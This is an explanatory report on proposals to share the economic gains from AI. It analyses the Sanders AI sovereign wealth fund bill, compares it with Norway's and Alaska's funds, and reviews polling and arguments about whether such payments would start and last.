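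The $850 billion value dates from June. In August, Zuckerman wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic could each be worth $1 trillion or more once they sold shares to the public. That would make little difference to the result. For a 5% stake in OpenAI alone to pay everyone $1,000 a year, the company would have to be worth about $137 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

None of these funds could come close to paying a basic income of $1,000 a month. Paying it to 270 million adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, nine times the Sanders payout. A fund would need $65 trillion to cover this, close to the value of all the company shares and mutual funds that American households own. Reason's headline *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) overstates the Sanders payment twelvefold, because the $1,000 is for a whole year.

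### Turning shares into cash

A share worth $100 produces $5 a year only if the company pays a dividend or someone sells part of the holding. OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable when Munis wrote about the bill in June, and growing companies usually reinvest what they earn. Sanders answered "We will see what happens" when asked what would happen if that continued.

His bill would not force the fund to sell shares to make its payments, but the fund would have little choice unless the companies paid large dividends. Selling 5% of its shares each year would leave it with about 60% of them after ten years, so the public would own about 30% of the companies instead of half. The fund could still hold its value if share prices rose by about 5% a year. But it would need to find buyers for up to $350 billion of shares every year, and prices might fall if investors expected these sales.

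The $7 trillion is also only an estimate, and the law itself could change it. Nobody has had to put a separate price on the AI business inside Google, and some of the other companies have no public share price. Investors might pay less for shares in a company whose largest owner had goals other than profit. If share prices fell by 30%, the payment would drop to about $716.

Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, argues that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. The government would get the shares for free, so it could not lose money it had spent on them. This also addresses economists' warning that a country with a budget deficit would have to borrow to buy shares. But the yearly payment would still fall if share prices fell.

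### Would companies stop investing?

A surprise tax on existing shares can't undo investments that companies have already made, but it can affect new ones. Under Sanders's "one-time" tax, whenever a company issued more shares to investors or staff, it would also have to give the government an equal number.

Suppose an AI company is worth $100 billion after the government has taken half, so its private owners hold $50 billion. The company then sells investors $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre. If the company is now worth $110 billion, the government's half is worth $55 billion, the new investors own $10 billion and the original owners have $45 billion. The original owners break even only if the data centre adds $20 billion to the company's value, twice what it cost.

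If the company borrowed the $10 billion or used its own profits, the government would share the cost and the gain, and the data centre would only have to be worth what it cost. So the rule would do the most harm to young companies that have no profits and must sell shares to grow. Sanders could drop the rule, but then the same sale would cut the public's stake from 50% to about 45%, and more sales would shrink it further.

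The $200 million threshold could also lead founders to hold back sales, because a company that earned $199 million from AI would owe nothing, while one that earned $201 million would owe half its shares. Taking a smaller share at first and a larger one as the company grew would reduce this incentive.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, also points out that Sanders has proposed halting new data centres until Congress passes laws on AI safety (*The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*). A long halt would probably reduce the value of the shares he wants the public to own, and so the size of the dividend. The two proposals are still consistent, because he wants the public to be able to slow AI down as well as profit from it.

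### The government as owner and regulator

The commission would hold exactly half of the votes, so it could block any decision that needs a majority but could not pass one alone. It would also appoint directors, who could put workers' welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of the company's finances. Supporters see these powers as the point of the plan, while critics such as Reason see them as government control of an industry. A commission that used them often could reduce the value of its own fund.

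Ownership could also make the government too lenient with AI companies. If a safety rule cut the companies' value by a tenth, the Sanders fund would lose $700 billion and everyone's yearly payment would fall by about $100. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies may like a public fund because it could protect them from regulation and competition. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's offer, and adds that 5% would be too little to cover the damage if AI is as disruptive as the company expects.

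The Sanders bill contains some protections. Commissioners could not own AI shares, and could not work for an AI company for five years after leaving. They would publish their votes every quarter. The fund could not bail out a failing AI company, and the commission could not use its votes to coordinate competitors. Congress would still be tempted to protect a source of money that voters like.

Cannon would avoid the problem by letting individuals own the shares, because she thinks governments are poor at picking stocks. An index fund would also spread the risk across many companies, but it would give the public little say in how AI companies behave. Fortune (2026) points out that owning shares would not by itself make those companies pay for the disruption they cause.

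### Companies that move abroad

Analysts who spoke to The Center Square, a news service, predicted that the Sanders tax would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and push them offshore. The bill addresses the simplest way to do this, in which a foreign company buys an American one on paper. Tax authorities would still treat the new company as American if the old shareholders owned more than half of it, or if its managers were mainly in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income were there.

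The rules exempt companies that do substantial business in their new home country. They also can't stop an engineer from founding her next company in London, or an investor from financing a data centre in the Gulf. This is why Trammell and Patel wanted a worldwide capital tax. A tax on AI sold to American customers would be harder to escape, because foreign companies would owe it too.

### What Norway and Alaska did

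Norway and Alaska have paid for public benefits from investment funds for decades. Both started with oil money, but they use the returns differently.

| | Norway | Alaska | Sanders proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the fund | About $2.1 trillion | Over $89 billion | About $7 trillion |
| Per resident | About $390,000 | About $120,000 | About $20,000 |
| What it owns | Shares in thousands of foreign companies, and other assets | A broad mix of assets | American AI companies |
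| Yearly spending | About 3% of the fund, as a guideline | About 5% of its average value over several years | Up to 5% of its value that year |
| Who benefits | The public budget | The state budget and residents, through cheques | Whatever mix Congress chooses |

Norway's fund pays for public services instead of sending citizens cheques. It now contributes more to the budget than the country's oil profits do, according to The Fulcrum. It invests outside Norway, partly to avoid pushing up prices at home, and usually owns only a small part of each company. A collapse in one industry would therefore hurt it much less than it would hurt a fund that owned only AI companies. Alaska's fund is also diversified, and spending is based on its average value over several years, so one bad year on the stock market doesn't cause a sudden cut.

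Alaska's cheques still vary a lot. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, which included one-off help with energy costs, then $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Five percent of the fund would be about $6,000 per resident, but most of the money Alaska withdraws goes to the state government, and legislators argue every year about how to split it. Congress would face the same choice under the Sanders bill, so the bill's $1,000 cheque is closer to a maximum than a guaranteed amount.

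The two funds were also easier to start. Alaska owned the land where companies drilled and Norway controlled the oil under its seabed, so both could charge for the oil from the beginning. AI companies already belong to their shareholders. Sanders's bill therefore opens by declaring AI "a public resource", built from books, music, computer code and conversations that people created over generations. People who accept this claim may see the tax as a late royalty payment, while others will see the government taking half of a company it did nothing to build.

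## Why do so many people doubt that AI gains will be shared?

Some people think the country could not afford payments that share the gains from AI, some think companies and politicians will never make them, and others think the payments would shrink once they began. The evidence best supports the last worry. Alaska has sent its residents a dividend every year since 1982, but the latest one was about a third of what the formula in state law would have given them. The United States could not easily afford a full basic income today, but it could afford smaller payments. Most Americans want a share of the gains, but Congress has not passed a law to provide one, so it is still unclear whether anyone will make the payments.

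### Most Americans want a share, and most do not expect one

In May 2026, The Economist and the polling company YouGov asked American adults how likely AI was to create economic gains that benefit everyone. YouGov (2026) reports that 64% thought it unlikely, 28% somewhat likely and 8% very likely. Democrats were the most doubtful, with 48% saying it was very unlikely, against 31% of Republicans. Young adults were more hopeful, and 45% of those under 30 thought shared gains were likely. But 60% of them were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families depend on.

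*The Just Report* covers a July poll by Just Capital, a non-profit that surveys the public about how companies should behave. In the poll, 65% of Americans and 62% of Republicans said everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth that AI companies generate. If both surveys represent the same public, at least 29% of Americans think everyone should benefit but doubt that everyone will. The figure would be about 42% if the two opinions were unrelated.

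Business leaders, who will decide how firms use AI, are also much more confident of gaining from it than their workers are. In the Milken Institute and Harris Poll survey, 68% of business leaders expected to be better off in five years, compared with 27% of workers, according to Fortune.

None of these questions covered why people were doubtful. Someone who says shared gains are unlikely may expect AI to produce little, or may expect it to produce a lot but think its owners will keep the gains.

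### What a country could afford

A basic income of $1,000 a month would cost the United States about $3.2 trillion a year, so people who think the country cannot afford it have a good case. But $1,000 a year for every American would cost about $340 billion, roughly a twentieth of the 2024 federal budget. The government already spends far more than that on social insurance, such as public pensions and health cover, which Fortune puts at two-thirds of federal spending.

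Growth would make larger payments possible. In the worked example where national income rose by half, a tax on capital income paid for a substantial basic income and still left the richest households much richer than everyone else. Sharing the gains would be hardest to afford if AI were only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaced, because many people would need help but the economy would have grown very little.

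### Promises from people who stand to profit

On 10 March 2026, Blue Rose Research asked 2,716 Americans how much they trusted government and technology industry leaders who say AI will create economic productivity that benefits everyone. Thirty-six percent trusted them on this and 56% distrusted them. Only 26% trusted the same leaders' assurances that AI will not cause widespread job losses.

The question combined politicians with technology executives, so it cannot show which group people distrust. Other polls asked only about companies. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% have none. Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year.

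Much of this suspicion comes from a general view of who gets ahead, rather than from AI itself. In December 2025, 64% of respondents to another Blue Rose poll said that things in America are rigged for the elite, while 26% said they are mostly fair for everyone. Harris voters chose "rigged" by 88% to 6%, but Trump voters were almost evenly split, with 41% choosing "rigged" and 47% "mostly fair". Even an AI company with an honest chief executive would have to overcome this view.

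An unpopular speaker can still be right, but people do have a reason to be wary. A company can gain goodwill and lighter regulation from a promise now and have to keep it only years later, if at all. Zuckerman reports that Donald Trump said in June, before anyone had agreed on terms, that "the public will become very rich" from a stake in AI companies. Even Altman, one of the best-known promoters of abundance, wrote in 2021 that most people would end up worse off unless policy changed.

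### Who would hand out the money

Many people distrust the governments that would have to collect and distribute the gains. In the Collective Intelligence Project's international survey, 56% distrusted their government to do what is right and 27% trusted it. The most common concern about a fund for AI wealth was corruption, which 49% named, while 32% named government interference.

Such distrust may be why they wanted public services locally but cash from a global fund, since recipients can easily check a cash payment. Someone promised $50 will notice if only $30 arrives, but may never learn where the money for a better hospital went.

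Fifty-two percent of respondents preferred that a small expert team run such a fund at the start, and 69% wanted a large representative council once it reached global scale. Forty-eight percent would choose the council's members primarily for their expertise, 34% preferred elections, and 11% wanted governments to appoint them. These preferences are hard to combine, because someone has to decide who counts as an expert.

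Americans want their government to act on AI but doubt that it will act well. Labow reported that eight in ten want it to make protecting workers a priority, yet about two-thirds doubt that government policy will ensure people use AI appropriately, according to CBS News. Few think one main party would handle AI better than the other, and 67% disapprove of Trump's performance on it (Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026)). These questions cover the handling of AI in general, so a voter could think a party very bad at regulating technology and still trust it to send out cheques, as it does for pensions.

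### Promises that earlier generations heard

In 1930 the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years the struggle for subsistence "may be solved, or be at least within sight of solution". He imagined a fifteen-hour working week, according to *Revisiting Keynes Predictions About Work and Leisure* (2024). The average American working week fell from 47 hours in 1930 to slightly under 39 in 1970, but then stopped falling (Government Executive, *Why Americans Work So Much Despite Economist John Maynard Keynes' Prediction*, 2016). Even at the earlier pace, it would not have reached fifteen hours until about 2090.

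Keynes forecast a fifteen-hour working week by 2030, but he had no power to bring it about. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* argues that the forecast is failing because the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s. In *The 15-Hour Week*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts agrees that the fifteen-hour week will not arrive by 2030, but he estimates that the hours a person in the United Kingdom can expect to spend on leisure and unpaid work over a lifetime have risen by 60% since 1931. People probably took much of that time as longer retirements, which pensions made possible.

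Trade Adjustment Assistance is a closer precedent, because Congress created it in 1962 specifically to compensate people who lost out from a change expected to make the country richer. It offered retraining and income support to Americans who lost their jobs to imports. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied areas that competed with Chinese imports and found that the programme supplied less than one cent of each additional dollar in government transfers. Disability, retirement and medical programmes supplied far more. Trade Adjustment Assistance lost its authority to accept new groups of workers in July 2022.

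In 2019 OpenAI promised to limit what investors could earn, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and to give anything above the limits to the non-profit that controlled the company. It has since removed those limits, which *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, cites as a sign of where AI profits will go. When OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, investors held ordinary shares with no limit on their returns, and the non-profit held about 26% of the company.

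The non-profit's 26% stake gives it more than the old rule would have if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success, but far less if AI creates the enormous wealth that the limits on investors' returns were meant to share. Suppose those limits had added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI paid out $1.2 trillion, the old rule would have given the non-profit $200 billion, and the stake would give it $312 billion. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the old rule would have given it $9 trillion, and the stake would give it $2.6 trillion.

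### Why a promise to share may be hard to keep

Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson have studied why promises of this kind are hard to make believable, which economists call the problem of credible commitment. They asked why European elites in the nineteenth century gave poorer men the vote instead of simply offering them money.

Suppose landowners fear a revolt only after a bad harvest, which happens one year in five. To prevent one, they promise every labourer $100 a year. Once the danger passes, they have no reason to keep paying, so a labourer can expect the money only in bad years, or $20 a year on average. Labourers who foresee this will not accept the promise. They may accept the vote, because it lets them help set taxes in good years too. In this model, a promise of money alone can be enough if the threat of revolt returns often.

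One reason to doubt a promise of AI dividends is that workers may be unable to enforce it. They have leverage now because they can strike, employers need their labour, and governments depend on taxes on their pay. If a politician promises cheques after AI has taken the jobs, the money would be due when workers have lost much of this leverage. On this argument, people should prefer something that takes effect now and is hard to reverse, such as shares in their own names, even if the amount is small at first.

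Drago and Laine claim that powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons: people produce profits and tax revenue, and they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. AI that replaces labour would remove the first reason. If the labour share fell from 60% to 30%, as in the earlier example, a government that taxed all income at the same rate would get 30% of its revenue from pay instead of 60%. Educating future workers would then raise less tax revenue, and a government short of money might cut schools even if parents still wanted human teachers.

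Drago and Laine compare AI-driven abundance with the resource curse, in which some countries rich in oil or minerals grow slowly and leave many people poor, partly because their rulers can live off the resource without a productive population. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts from natural resources per person between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, argue that autocrats pay for welfare when they need to avert a serious threat to their rule.

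Drago and Laine expect the resource curse to be worse with AI than with oil, because oil still requires some workers and eventually runs out. AI could also do the work of officials and soldiers, and help a government detect a revolt early. A country that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income might fall behind rivals that didn't. Drago and Laine propose watching for a rise in corporate taxes' share of government revenue, which averaged 11.5% in OECD countries in 2022.

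Drago and Laine accept that abundance would soften this, because people could lose all their influence and still live comfortably. But they argue that neither competition between countries nor greed has a natural stopping point, so nobody should rely on an arrangement in which they have no power. They also think better institutions alone would not be stable, and want technology that keeps people economically useful.

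### What voters can win without economic power

Retired people are the best evidence against this argument. They can't strike and they earn little taxable pay, yet they receive some of the largest transfers in rich countries. In another YouGov poll from May 2026, 67% of Americans wanted Social Security benefits increased and 2% wanted them reduced. Voting seems to be enough to protect a payment when most voters expect to receive it one day.

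Pensioners have advantages that recipients of an AI dividend might lack. Many people think pensioners earned their pensions. In the same poll, 34% thought that most recipients pay in more than they get back, while 18% thought the reverse. An AI dividend would need a similar justification, and the belief that AI is built on shared human knowledge might supply one. Pensioners also benefit from the fact that their governments still depend on workers, who are often the pensioners' children.

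A second reply, which Drago and Laine discuss themselves, is that Norway's people have benefited from its oil money. Norway was a stable democracy with little corruption before it discovered oil. Research they cite by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Drago and Laine answer that few countries are as well governed as Norway. Still, the countries where most of the leading AI work takes place include the United States, an established democracy, as well as China, and the findings on oil have different implications for each.

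The argument also assumes that machines can do nearly all work. If some essential tasks still need people, as Charles Jones expects, the workers who do them could become very hard to replace, and a strike by a few of them might stop a great deal of production. But they might use that leverage to raise their own pay rather than to win a dividend for everyone.

For now, workers' loss of bargaining power is a good reason to worry that sharing would not last, but a weaker reason to think it could never start. Nobody has observed a democracy in which most adults could vote but had no economic role. The outcome would depend on whether elections still decided who governed, and very rich owners could influence elections without abolishing them.

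### Countries without a leading AI company

Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, and nearly all the detailed American plans for sharing AI gains would pay only people in the United States. A fund holding half of the large AI companies might pay each American about $1,000 a year. Dividing the same money among everyone in the world would give each person a little over $40. A Kenyan typist or a Filipino call-centre worker who lost her job to an American AI system could not vote in the election that decided who got the money.

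Voters in rich countries are more willing to share abroad than this suggests. *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* (Fabre, 2025) reports a survey of 12,001 people in eleven high-income countries, including the United States, Japan, Russia and seven European countries. Among respondents who were not indifferent, 64% favoured an international income tax on the richest 3% of the world's people to reduce poverty in poorer countries. The tax would transfer 5% of the world's income. Fabre did not ask about AI.

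But people rarely think about global inequality. Respondents asked to divide the revenue of a global wealth tax among five uses gave public services in low-income countries 17.5% on average, slightly less than an equal share. Global inequality almost never appeared when people named important issues that public debate neglects. Support was also among the lowest in the United States, and majorities elsewhere may matter little if the AI companies are based and taxed there.

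Rich countries' past behaviour is another reason for doubt. At least 70% of Fabre's respondents accepted the idea that developed countries should give 0.7% of their national output in foreign aid. The United Nations adopted a target of that size in 1970, but only a handful of countries meet it.

Fabre's experiment suggests that doubting that wealth will be shared can reduce support for sharing it. Only 33% of people thought large international transfers were likely within fifteen years. He told a random half of respondents about steps that countries had already taken, such as a levy on shipping. This raised the share who thought transfers likely by 7 percentage points, and the share of global policies that people supported by 1 point. If the information worked only by changing what people expected, believing that transfers are likely raises support by about 18 points. But hearing that other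 countries are contributing might also persuade people directly. People also underestimated their compatriots' support for a global climate plan, with the median guess 16 points too low. Nobody seems to have tested whether Americans make the same mistake about sharing AI gains.

Countries without AI companies can still get a share of the gains by taxing AI services sold to their residents. Those with savings can also buy shares in AI companies abroad, just as Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns shares in thousands of foreign companies. The poorest countries have the smallest markets to tax and the least money to invest, so neither method would help them much.

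### What happened to Alaska's dividend

For more than three decades, Alaska paid its Permanent Fund Dividend (PFD) automatically, using a formula tied to the performance of its oil fund. Then oil prices fell and the state ran short of money. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment to $1,022 from an expected $2,052, according to *How does the PFD belong to you?*, a page by state politician Kevin J. McCabe. One sitting and two former legislators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs", as quoted in Peninsula Clarion's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Walker’s veto of PFD funds*. The state constitution restricts laws that reserve income for one purpose, and the court found no exception for the dividend.

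The formula is still in state law, but legislators do not have to follow it. The table compares the formula amount with what residents received in each of four years. The 2017 figures come from Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017), the 2023 figures from Juneau Empire's *This year’s PFD is a budget-balancing $1,304. Is this the new normal?*, and the 2026 formula figure from the Juneau Independent. The figure for the 2026 payment, which includes $200 of energy relief, comes from *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

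| Year | Dividend under the formula | Dividend paid | Share of the formula amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2,052 | $1,022 | 50% |
| 2017 | Over $2,300 | $1,100 | Just under half |
| 2023 | About $3,800 | About $1,300 | About a third |
| 2026 | Over $3,500 | $1,200 | About a third |

Fortune (2025) reports that lawmakers widely consider Alaska's dividend formula unaffordable. The fund has kept growing and now pays for 50% to 60% of state operations in an ordinary year (Brooks, 2025, *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*), so dividends compete with schools and health care for money. Mike Dunleavy, Walker's successor, proposed a full dividend in all eight of his budgets, and the legislature rejected it every time.

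Alaskans still benefit when money cut from their dividend cheques pays for schools, so they did not lose the full amount. But Alaska has no state income tax, and a smaller dividend takes the same amount from everyone. Losing $1,000 takes 5% from someone with an income of $20,000 and 0.5% from someone with $200,000. A tax on high incomes would have put more of the cost on richer residents.

Alaska's voters still have some influence over the size of the dividend. Brooks notes that since 2020, lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years, and the 2026 payment followed that pattern. Walker, running for governor again in June 2026, proposed ending the dividend with one last payment of $10,000 (Stone (2026), in *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*). At a 5% annual return, that payment would earn a resident $500 a year, half of the basic 2026 dividend.

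Alaska's constitution protects the money in the state's Permanent Fund but not the cheques, so the public kept the fund while the payments shrank. The same could happen to an AI dividend. Under the Sanders bill, Congress would vote every year from the start on how much to pay out, which became the practice in Alaska only after 2016. If the law instead paid a fixed share automatically, as Social Security pays its benefits, the payment would be harder to cut quietly, although a later Congress could still change the law.

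### The American payments of 2020 and 2021

The pandemic showed how quickly a government can distribute money when it chooses to. Congress approved payments of $1,200 per adult in late March 2020, and the first reached bank accounts about three weeks later. It later added payments of $600 and $1,400. People with higher incomes received less or nothing, but an eligible adult received $3,200, more than three years' worth of the largest proposed AI dividend. These payments are strong evidence that Americans can accept giving cash to almost everyone.

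The pandemic cheques stopped when the emergency eased, and no one had promised to continue them. But many supporters of the expanded child tax credit wanted to make it permanent. For 2021, Congress raised the credit to as much as $3,600 per child and extended the full amount to the poorest families, paying half of it in monthly instalments. On the Census Bureau's supplemental measure, which counts such benefits, child poverty fell to 5.2% that year. Congress let the expansion lapse, and the rate rose to 12.4% in 2022, partly because the other pandemic payments had ended too. The expansion may have been easier to end than a pension because children cannot vote and their parents are a smaller group than the people who expect to draw a pension.

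The US government borrowed much of the money for its pandemic cheques, and fast-rising prices in 2021 and 2022 made further payments harder to defend, regardless of how much of the inflation the cheques had caused. A tax on AI profits could fund payments without borrowing. But if Congress passed those payments as a temporary response to a wave of layoffs, they would end unless it kept renewing them, even though the jobs lost to AI might never return, unlike the jobs that came back after the pandemic.
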